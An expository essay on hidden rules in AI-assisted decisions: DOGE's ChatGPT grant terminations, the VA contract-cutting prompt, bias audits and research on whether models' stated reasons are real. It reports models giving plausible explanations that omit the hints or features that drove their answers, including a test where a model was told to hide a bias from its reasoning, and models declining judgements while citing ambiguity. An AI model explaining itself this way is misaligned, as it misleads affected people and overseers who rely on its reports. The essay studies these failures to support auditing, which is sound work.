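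Each of these reasons would have given its reader a way to respond. The Albany foundation could have replied that repairing a Dutch house has nothing to do with diversity programmes. The film-makers could have gone to a lawyer, since their reason is close to an admission that the government cancelled the grant because of the race of the people in the film. Fox confirmed this when he testified that the film counted as DEI because it focused on a single race.

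The termination letters gave neither reason. The officials sent materially identical notices to all the grantees, and in the version that McMahon reproduces, the only detail specific to the recipient is a mail-merge field for the grant number. The letter says the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It adds that the NEH is redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda, and cites an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. It doesn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or the content of any project.

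The passage about non-compliance was misleading as well as vague, because the officials had not found that any particular grantee had broken the terms. A grantee who believed it might have spent weeks collecting receipts and progress reports to rebut an accusation that played no part in the decision. The letter also offered no way to appeal. It said that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification process and invited grantees to write to McDonald only with urgent questions. DOGE staff had drafted the letters, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

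When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he readily found mistakes. For example, ChatGPT had linked a plan to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps to "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and he agreed that this mischaracterised the grant. The grantees, who knew the projects best, could presumably have found many more such errors if they had seen the rationales in April 2025.

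They had to wait for litigation instead. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. None set out the criteria for selecting grants or mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. The judge ordered a proper search, and the government then produced about 3,700 more. Fox's prompt came to light because he had kept it in a spreadsheet next to the descriptions and answers. If he had typed his questions into a chat window and deleted the conversation, the court might have had only his recollection.

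### Who answers for the output

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to show how a grant might relate to DEI and to inform the rationale. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". On this account, any viewpoint discrimination in the labels was ChatGPT's fault.

McMahon rejected the argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and its officials then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in its official actions. The government also argued that the court would have to check whether each grant's label was correct. She replied that accuracy was irrelevant, because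 the officials marked a grant for termination once it had the label, whether or not the label was correct.

This seems right, and it rules out an excuse that any institution might try. But the facts were unusually favourable to the grantees. Fox defended several of the labels under oath, so the judge did not have to decide what happens when an official sincerely disowns an output he approved without checking. She also relied on constitutional limits on government, which do not bind private lenders or employers in the same way.

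Her ruling rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal power over NEH grants. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so it remains open whether an agency must announce a prompt that has binding practical effect, and whether it acts arbitrarily when it applies a term it has not defined. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected grantee of the ruling, but did not order it to pay out the grants immediately.

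The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes an earlier appeal from the grantees' side. In August 2025 the American Council of Learned Societies appealed against an order dismissing part of its case, and in September the federal appeals court in New York refused to speed the appeal up. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the May 2026 judgment. Such an appeal could succeed without the court deciding who is responsible for AI output, because the government maintains that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and has no general power to overturn an agency's decision. The Supreme Court leaned towards that view in two emergency orders in 2025. McMahon held that those orders did not control her case because it concerned the Constitution and not the enforcement of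 a contract.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In June 2025 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published the prompts of another DOGE tool in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health*. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had written the tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. A language model read part of each contract and labelled the contract "munchable" or not.

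Lavingia's prompt was far more detailed than Fox's question. It protected direct patient care and marked as "munchable" any work on DEI, any service that the department's own employees could easily perform, and a group of "soft services" that included data management and healthcare technology management. Lavingia told the model to be more aggressive with contracts under which the department orders work as needed. Contractors could have challenged each of these criteria if they had seen them, but they had no way of learning them until ProPublica obtained the code.

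The rules were detailed but still unworkable. Whether the VA's employees could easily take over a service depends on staffing, skills and pay. A contract seldom contains that information, so the model had to guess, and its guesses became the criterion. Some of the instructions also conflicted. Lavingia had told the model to spare computer systems that directly support patient care, but a contract to maintain hospital technology could fit either that description or the "soft services" category.

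Another rule did not appear in the prompt. The software sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 1,600 words, and the opening pages of a federal contract often contain little about the work. A contractor got no credit for a link to patient care that appeared only on page 20. ProPublica also found that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone auditing such a system needs the prompt and either the surrounding code or a copy of the text the model received.

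The evidence that a prompt changed final decisions is weaker for the VA contracts than for the humanities grants. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. Lavingia said that staff checked the flagged contracts and that he would never advise anyone simply to follow his code's recommendations. The department may have cancelled those two dozen for other reasons.

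### Settings outside the institution's prompt

An institution can write a careful prompt and still apply rules it has never read. If its staff use a ready-made chatbot, the model usually receives the vendor's system prompt before their question. Most vendor instructions concern tone, length and topics to avoid, but even a general request for brevity could affect which facts appear in the summary of Ms Varga's interview. These instructions can also change overnight. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. An office that connects its own software directly to a model can avoid many of these instructions, although the model still reflects the vendor's training. McMahon does not say which version of ChatGPT Fox used, so nobody can tell from her opinion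 whether OpenAI's standing instructions affected his results.

A cut-off score can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose the housing office has ten places a month and offers them to the ten households with the highest scores. The tenth household scores 74 in March and 81 in April. Ms Varga, with a score of 78, would have got a place in March but not in April. An auditor would not find 74 or 81 in the software's settings, and would have to compare each month's scores with the offers to find the cut-off. Publishing the method would still help Ms Varga, because she could ask how close she came and whether waiting a month might change the result.

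Version changes are easy to overlook because they can happen without anyone at the institution doing anything. Vendors often let customers request a model by a general name and later connect that name to a newer version. Customers can sometimes choose a fixed, dated version, but vendors eventually retire those.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured the effect of such an update in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. The March version answered 84 percent of the questions correctly and the June version 51 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined an earlier form of this test, which had used only prime numbers, and argued that the model had not lost an ability. In their view, neither version could do the task, and the newer one had switched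 its habitual answer from "prime" to "not prime". If a model's habitual answer to an unclear yes-or-no question changes between versions, applicants with unclear files go from approval to refusal even though the prompt has not changed. These models are long out of date, and newer ones handle such arithmetic far better, but the disagreement among models over the St. Louis households suggests that the risk remains for questions of policy.

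A housing office can check for this before it switches to a new version. Suppose it reruns 500 closed files on the new version and 40 recommendations change. It should also rerun the files on the old version, because some answers will change by chance. If 35 recommendations change in that rerun, the update may have made little difference. If only 5 change, and 34 of the new version's 40 changes are from supported housing to emergency shelter, the office is about to adopt a stricter allocation rule. The office should then decide whether it wants that rule, as it would if a manager had proposed it in a memo.

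## Hidden rules that a model learned in training

If a model update introduces a stricter rule, that rule won't appear in the housing office's prompt, and the vendor probably never wrote it down either. Models acquire most of their tendencies in training, so an institution that buys a model to process case files gets those tendencies too.

### How training leaves a rule behind

If a phrase or kind of person usually comes before an outcome in the training text, the model will tend to give that outcome a higher probability when either appears. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) explains how this might affect criminal cases. American charging documents state that a defendant "did unlawfully, willfully, knowingly, and corruptly" commit a crime. Police and prosecutors issue press releases that newspapers repeat, while defence lawyers mostly avoid drawing attention to their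 clients' cases. More than nine in ten convictions follow a guilty plea, and cases that prosecutors drop leave little text. The public record therefore contains far more writing in favour of charging people than in favour of letting them go. Developers seldom publish what they trained on, so we can only infer whether this explains a particular model's behaviour.

A model can also learn tendencies from the ratings that people give its answers. Raters may reward a confident tone, or agreement with whatever the user seems to believe (*sycophancy*). Developers also use this later stage of training to reduce known biases, and they can overcorrect.

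Reading the prompt won't reveal the rules a model learned in training. Training sets the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that together determine the probability of each token, and no single number corresponds to a sentence such as "mark down applicants who left a question blank". An agency often cannot inspect the training data either, because commercial licences tend to prevent customers from seeing it, as The Regulatory Review points out. In practice, an institution has to look for learned patterns in the model's outputs.

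### The matched-pair test

Suppose an employee at Ms Varga's housing office suspects that the model favours households that had help from an advice charity, although the prompt doesn't mention charities. The employee could compare past recommendations for households with and without this help, but that would not settle the question, because charities may take on the most desperate cases.

Instead she takes 1,000 closed files and makes two copies of each, identical except that version A includes the sentence "An advice charity helped with this application" and version B leaves it out. She runs all 2,000 copies through the system the office uses, with the same prompt, retrieved documents, settings and model version. She starts a new session for each copy so that no file can affect the next. Then she counts how often the model recommends supported housing.

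| | Version B approved | Version B refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A approved** | 410 | 90 |
| **Version A refused** | 40 | 460 |

In 870 files both copies got the same result. The gap comes entirely from the other 130. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average difference over *n* files is

D = (1/n) × Σ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) = (b − c) / n

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the results for file *i* in versions A and B, *b* is the number of files approved only in version A, and *c* is the number approved only in version B. The result is (90 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points in favour of households backed by a charity.

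Another thousand files would have produced a somewhat different gap. The *standard error* estimates how much the gap would vary from sample to sample:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives √(130 − 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.0113, or 1.13 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. Zero is well outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

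Using pairs makes the test much more precise. If the employee had compared 1,000 files that mention a charity with 1,000 different files that don't, the same approval rates (50 and 45 percent) would have given an interval from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Even with pairs, detecting small gaps takes a lot of files. If about 13 percent of pairs split, as they did here, the office has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap with 400 files, but it would need about 10,000 for the same chance of detecting a 1-point gap. Many offices don't have that many.

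### Names, company descriptions and writing style

Economists have long tested hiring by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings, with a distinctively Black name on one profile in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

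The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, returned a yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed none for gender either. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to align the models first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This fits the sequence of OpenAI models they tested, but they could not confirm it without access to the training. An employer that changed models during these years could have reversed its hidden rule without changing its prompt.

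These prompts gave the firm's name, the job title, the location and the date, but didn't describe the job or the company. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that prompts this simple can hide a regularity in a model's decisions. The researchers used real IT workers' CVs, changed the names, and included an instruction against discrimination in every prompt. With a simple prompt, the models treated the two groups almost identically. When the researchers added material a real employer might include, such as text about company culture from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any of the main results was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

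The gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which had seemed the most likely cause. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked the models to write a short explanation before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a reader would not have noticed anything wrong. An employer's test of last year's prompt may not apply to this year's, even if the only change is an added paragraph about the company.

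Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy that doesn't rely on instructions. They located the pattern in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to race or gender and shifted it to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't have. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025. Gao and colleagues have tested newer ones, but only with plain prompts. Their null result for GPT-5.4-mini therefore does not show that the model would stay neutral if the prompt included a page about company culture.

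A rule that a model learns in training may have nothing to do with race or gender. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined whether models favour applications that they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common, and had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each. A model then compared the person's summary with its own and picked one as the stronger.

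Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67 to 82 percent for the larger models after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. The bias is the difference between two probabilities, so 82 percent means that GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human-written one 9 times. Some of that preference could still reflect better writing that the adjustment missed, so the researchers asked 18 people to judge a subset of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own summaries even where these judges preferred the human-written ones.

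Head-to-head choices between two versions of the same CV exaggerate the bias that would occur in a real applicant pool, so Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist in which five human-written and five model-written CVs competed for four interviews. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its bias only from 82 to 61 percent. Combining its vote with those of two small models that had little self-preference reduced the bias to 30 percent. The study covers models up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and its results may not apply to current models. If they do, applicants who write their own statements are at a disadvantage that they could not foresee from the published criteria.

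### Testing several features at once

An auditor who tests one feature at a time can miss rules that depend on a combination of features. Suppose the housing model discounts a letter from a relative only when the applicant has also left questions blank. To find this rule, the office needs four versions of each file, with and without the letter and with and without the blanks. The number of versions doubles with every added feature, so ten features would require 1,024. Researchers can avoid creating every version by giving each file a random mix of features and using regression to estimate each feature's effect.

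Pulvino and colleagues used a design of this kind. They started from 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences and varied the suspect's name and race, the user's role (prosecutor or defence lawyer) and the length of the prompt. They also wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw in it, ranging from a minor inconsistency to unconstitutional conduct by the police. GPT-3.5-Turbo processed each version 30 times and wrote more than 140,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly it recommended prosecution. A score above 50 out of 100 meant filing charges. In its simplest form, their regression is

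score = constant + β₁(white suspect) + β₂(prosecutor) + β₃(short prompt) + report effect + error

Each β is the average change in the score when that feature changes and the others stay the same. The report effect accounts for whatever makes one police report stronger than another, so the estimates come from comparing versions of the same report, as in a matched-pair test.

The suspect's race made almost no difference (0.45 points, within the range of chance). The prosecutor's role added 3.9 points, and a short prompt added 12.2. The high scores throughout surprised the researchers. When a defence lawyer used the detailed prompt, minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 points, while a severe flaw lowered it by 35. The researchers estimated that a prosecutor who used the short prompt on a severely flawed case would still have received an average score of about 60. One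 memo for a defence lawyer predicted charges in a drug case although it acknowledged that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

Pulvino and colleagues varied the suspect's name and also facts that ought to matter. They found the problem because the recommendation barely changed when those facts did. The model would have passed a test that varied only the name. A housing office can run a similar test by adding a serious medical diagnosis to its files and checking that the recommendations change.

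The case for a general bias towards prosecution is weaker than the number of memos suggests. The memos come from only 20 incidents, all of which had led to an arrest. The researchers compared the scores only with one another, not with what experienced prosecutors would have decided, so some of the high scores may have been reasonable. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and "file charges" can be a correct forecast. The short and detailed prompts also used different scoring scales, which may account for part of the 12 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old when the study appeared, and in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues it was the only model that favoured white names. Pulvino and colleagues expect newer models to have default tendencies too, but did not test any. The model's weak response to legal flaws is their most convincing result, because it doesn't depend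 on knowing the right score for any case.

### Telling a rule from noise

As with a new model version, the employee has to rerun unchanged files to see how many of the 130 split results are noise. Suppose 80 files come out differently in a second run of version A, 42 in one direction and 38 in the other. Then much of the splitting in the original test was probably noise. Noise doesn't explain the 5-point gap, because random changes go in both directions about equally and largely cancel out. But she can no longer conclude that the charity made the difference for each of the 90 households approved only in version A.

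Gao and colleagues needed this check because a model's answers can vary even with the temperature set to zero, contrary to their assumption. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports a test of three models on summaries of 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed. The researchers asked each model 20 times which side should win each case, using the same wording and temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The researchers suspect the cause is tiny rounding differences between the servers that handle the requests. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only different weightings of the arguments.

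Those percentages count a question as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differs, so they overstate how often two runs would disagree. A *flip rate* measures that directly. If a model approves a file *k* times in *m* runs, the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is

2k(m − k) / (m(m − 1))

If a file is approved in 14 of 20 runs, the chance that two different runs picked at random disagree is 168/380, or 44 percent. With 19 approvals, it is 10 percent. The system's flip rate is the average of this chance over all the files.

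Newer models may be steadier, though the closest recent evidence concerns a different task. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs on 89.8 percent of items about whether an argument was persuasive, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 58.5 percent. A model is also more likely to give the same answer in all of three runs than in all of 20.

Rewording an instruction can also change a model's decisions, even when the meaning stays the same. An office can measure this effect by running the same files with both wordings and subtracting the rate at which decisions change when the original instruction is simply repeated. If 6 percent of decisions change on repetition and 10 percent change with the new wording, the wording accounts for roughly 4 percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026) made a similar comparison for 25 models that grade or judge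 text. On all four types of task, rewording reduced agreement below the level each model reached when the prompt was repeated, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two. The loss was greatest when models had to place something on an ordered scale, at more than three times the loss on the next worst task.

An office can't solve this just by lowering the model's temperature. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can become more consistent across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to wording. Searching for the best wording may not work either, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no wording that consistently outperformed the others across datasets. An arbitrary choice of wording works as a hidden rule because it stays fixed and affects every file the same way.

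Repeated runs are still useful for finding close cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran each moral dilemma 15 times. They used the first run as the baseline and the other 14 to measure how much the verdicts varied. Changes to the text were most likely to flip the verdict in dilemmas where it had also varied between runs. A housing office could send files whose recommendations vary between runs to an experienced officer, without showing him the recommendation.

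### What a test can miss

An auditor can only detect a model's reliance on features she thinks to vary. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias linked to names that suggest race, ethnicity or caste. But when a model compared two CVs side by side, their order significantly affected which one it picked. A standard bias audit that only swapped names would have missed this effect. According to The Regulatory Review, Amazon's developers scrapped their hiring model because they couldn't guarantee that it was free of other biases.

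When an auditor tests hundreds of features, some will appear to affect the model's decisions only by chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, this happens to about five in every hundred features that have no effect, so the auditor has to set a stricter threshold or repeat the test on new files. A single change to a file can also signal several things about a person. Karvonen and Marks tested whether models responded to membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university, and they acknowledge that a university's name signals prestige and region as well as race.

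Outsiders have a more basic difficulty because they usually lack the housing office's system prompt, retrieved documents and real files. A journalist can buy access to the same model, and testing it can give grounds for suspicion, but it can't establish how the office's own system treats people. Roy and colleagues treat the configured system, not the model alone, as the thing to audit, and the effect of Meta's company description supports this approach. The institution can test its own system at modest cost, but it may not want to know the result.

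### The same quirk in many institutions

If Ms Varga's city turns her down, she can try the next one, but this helps her less if that city uses the same model. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a similar argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They hold that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral concern in itself, and that someone rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. But when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the same silly reason can exclude that person from a wide range of opportunities.

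Suppose ten employers each reject 20 percent of qualified applicants for arbitrary reasons. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If all ten use one model with one fixed quirk, the chance is one in five, because all ten reject the same people, even though the average employer is no more arbitrary than before. The first step of Creel and Hellman's argument applies better to employers than to a public housing office, where even one arbitrary refusal can leave a family living in a car.

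How far this applies depends on how similar the models are. In the legal experiment, pairs of models agreed on 70 to 79 percent of answers, although none agreed with the actual court more than 54 percent of the time. Similar training could explain the agreement between models, but so could a slant in the case summaries that all three received. The models differed more in the hiring results, where some favoured Black names and others showed no gap. Hidden rules may therefore vary by vendor, and employers that use the same vendor will often share them.

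Employers commonly share a vendor. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, and that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The claims remain unproven. One advantage of a shared model is that a vendor that finds a penalty can remove it for every customer at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of recruiters. Each employer would still have to test its own prompt, because a paragraph about company culture in the prompt might bring the penalty back.

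## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Asking the model why it recommended emergency shelter and pasting the reply into Ms Varga's notice would be easier for her housing office than testing the system on thousands of altered files. Any current model will write a fluent paragraph about her income, her children and her sister's sofa, but that paragraph may have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

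An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose the paragraph gives the sister's sofa as the reason, but the model would have recommended supported housing if Ms Varga hadn't left two questions blank. The paragraph is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited the blank questions would be faithful, but most readers would find it absurd. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that models' explanations of their own output are usually very plausible. Developers train models to write coherent, helpful replies, and models tend to agree with whoever is asking, but neither of these makes an explanation faithful.

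### Why the explanation is new text

A model arrives at the recommendation "shelter" through a very large number of arithmetic operations on the prompt, and it keeps no record in words of which parts of the file mattered. If an official then types "Why?", the model continues the text one token at a time, as it did before, and produces the kind of explanation that tends to follow such a file and recommendation.

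Herrewijnen and colleagues consider genuine introspection unlikely, because the model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. This claim is slightly too strong when the office asks for the explanation in the same session. The software then keeps intermediate results from the earlier text, so some information about what drove the answer could reach the explanation, though this isn't guaranteed. If the office sends the file and the outcome to a fresh session or to another vendor's model, those intermediate results are not available.

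An explanation written before the answer can influence it, but the model can still draw on everything else in the file. In one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, asking the model for reasons was enough to remove the racial gap. If an office tests its system without explanations and turns them on later, the system it uses may therefore decide differently from the one it tested.

### Planting a hint

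There is no complete list of a model's real reasons to compare its explanation with, so researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this method well known. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then picked A more often on the next question and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

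In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors applied the method to models that write a reasoning trace. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the trace 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace that looks careful may still omit what changed the answer.

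In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged across models from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

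These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. A keyword search backed by a panel of three other models put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, that method gave 97.3 percent and the Claude judge gave 53.9 percent, because the keyword search counted any reference to the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this study and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard and possibly an update to the model. Some answers will also have switched by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

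A housing file can easily contain a hint of this kind, such as a team leader's note that the family could manage in a shelter. The trace might mention the note, discuss income and health, and then recommend a shelter. An official who reads the trace can't tell whether the note determined the recommendation.

By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The prompt asked for one option, and a short answer has little room for anything else, so Young reads too much into the gap by describing it as suppression. The gap still matters for notices, because an office is more likely to quote the model's final answer than its trace.

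### Changing a fact and comparing the reasons

Real case files contain facts that may or may not affect a decision, and *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanations identify the ones that did. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

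To put a number on the mismatch, the researchers first measure how much a fact affects the answers:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

Here P(y) is the share of runs that give answer *y* to the original question, and P′(y) is the share after the change. The effect is zero if the change makes no difference. With the raw percentages from the nursing example, the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42. The second measure is the share of explanations that give the fact as a reason, which was zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across all the facts in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in line with their real influence, and 0 means no relation.

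Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions designed to provoke stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, collecting 50 answers to each version of a question. On the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on stereotypes), so the ranking of the models means little.

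In one question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned this in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

Another question described a rich man and a low-income man and asked which was incompetent. Both GPT models nearly always declined to choose, and their stated reason was that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models frequently picked one of the men, although the description was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models avoid judgements when a question mentions a social group, and that the explanations leave this out. A housing model could similarly avoid a judgement when a file mentions race or disability, and the official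 would read that the evidence was inconclusive.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven later ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model read 30 files for each task and suggest features that might affect decisions. Then they ran matched-pair tests on between 1,336 and 2,500 files per task. They kept a feature if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The features that passed included gender, ethnicity and, in loan applications, formal writing. They shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

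Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with the same finances. Where the decision changed between versions of an application, the model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 percent of responses. In one pair of applications, identical except for a sentence about religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Because the researchers ran each version only once, chance could explain the difference in that pair, but it can't explain the average difference in approvals over 2,500 applications.

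To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues wrote biases into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and in half the tests told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The method caught 85 percent of these secret biases. The set-up matters to institutions as much as the result, because it means whoever writes the system prompt can add a rule and keep it out of the stated reasons.

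A model's reasoning can mention a fact and still misstate whether it affected the decision. Grok's reasoning often noted an applicant's probable background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The researchers counted that as disclosure, but the background may still have affected the decision.

### Asking what would change the answer

Ms Varga might not care why the model recommended a shelter if she could learn what would have got her a flat. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could give that kind of counterfactual explanation for their own decisions. In one task, a model judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter the person's details so that its answer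 would flip, and submitted the altered details in a fresh session.

On the income task, 97 percent of the suggested changes flipped the answer, but many were far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often suggested the largest house the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent. Every model found the exact smallest change in less than a third of cases on every task. Random variation wasn't the main reason for the failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, the only model the researchers checked for this, 91 percent of the failed changes kept failing under all 50 rewordings of the question.

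Both errors would harm an applicant. If the model overstates what Ms Varga needs to change, the office tells her to find a job, clear her debts and get a letter from her sister when the letter alone would have been enough. If the model understates it, she gets the letter and the office turns her down again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report much better results for some models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one statement follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's answer ranged from 3 percent for the smallest Llama model to 96.5 percent for a larger one. This share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

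The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the income study. Anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing where the model's threshold lies. A housing priority depends on a threshold that combines age, income and months without a home, which is closer to the income task. Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model first list the words behind its answer. It then more often edited the words that people had marked as important, but its edits did not flip the answer more reliably, so the explanations looked more human without being more faithful.

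### The case for partial trust

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a later study with the same lead author. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave an observer (another language model) one case and the first model's answer to it, and had the observer predict the answer to a second case that differed in one or two respects. The observer did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

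gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning traces gave similar results. A model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than an explanation by an outside model that had reached the same answer. This advantage is small, but it is hard to explain if models have no information about how they decide.

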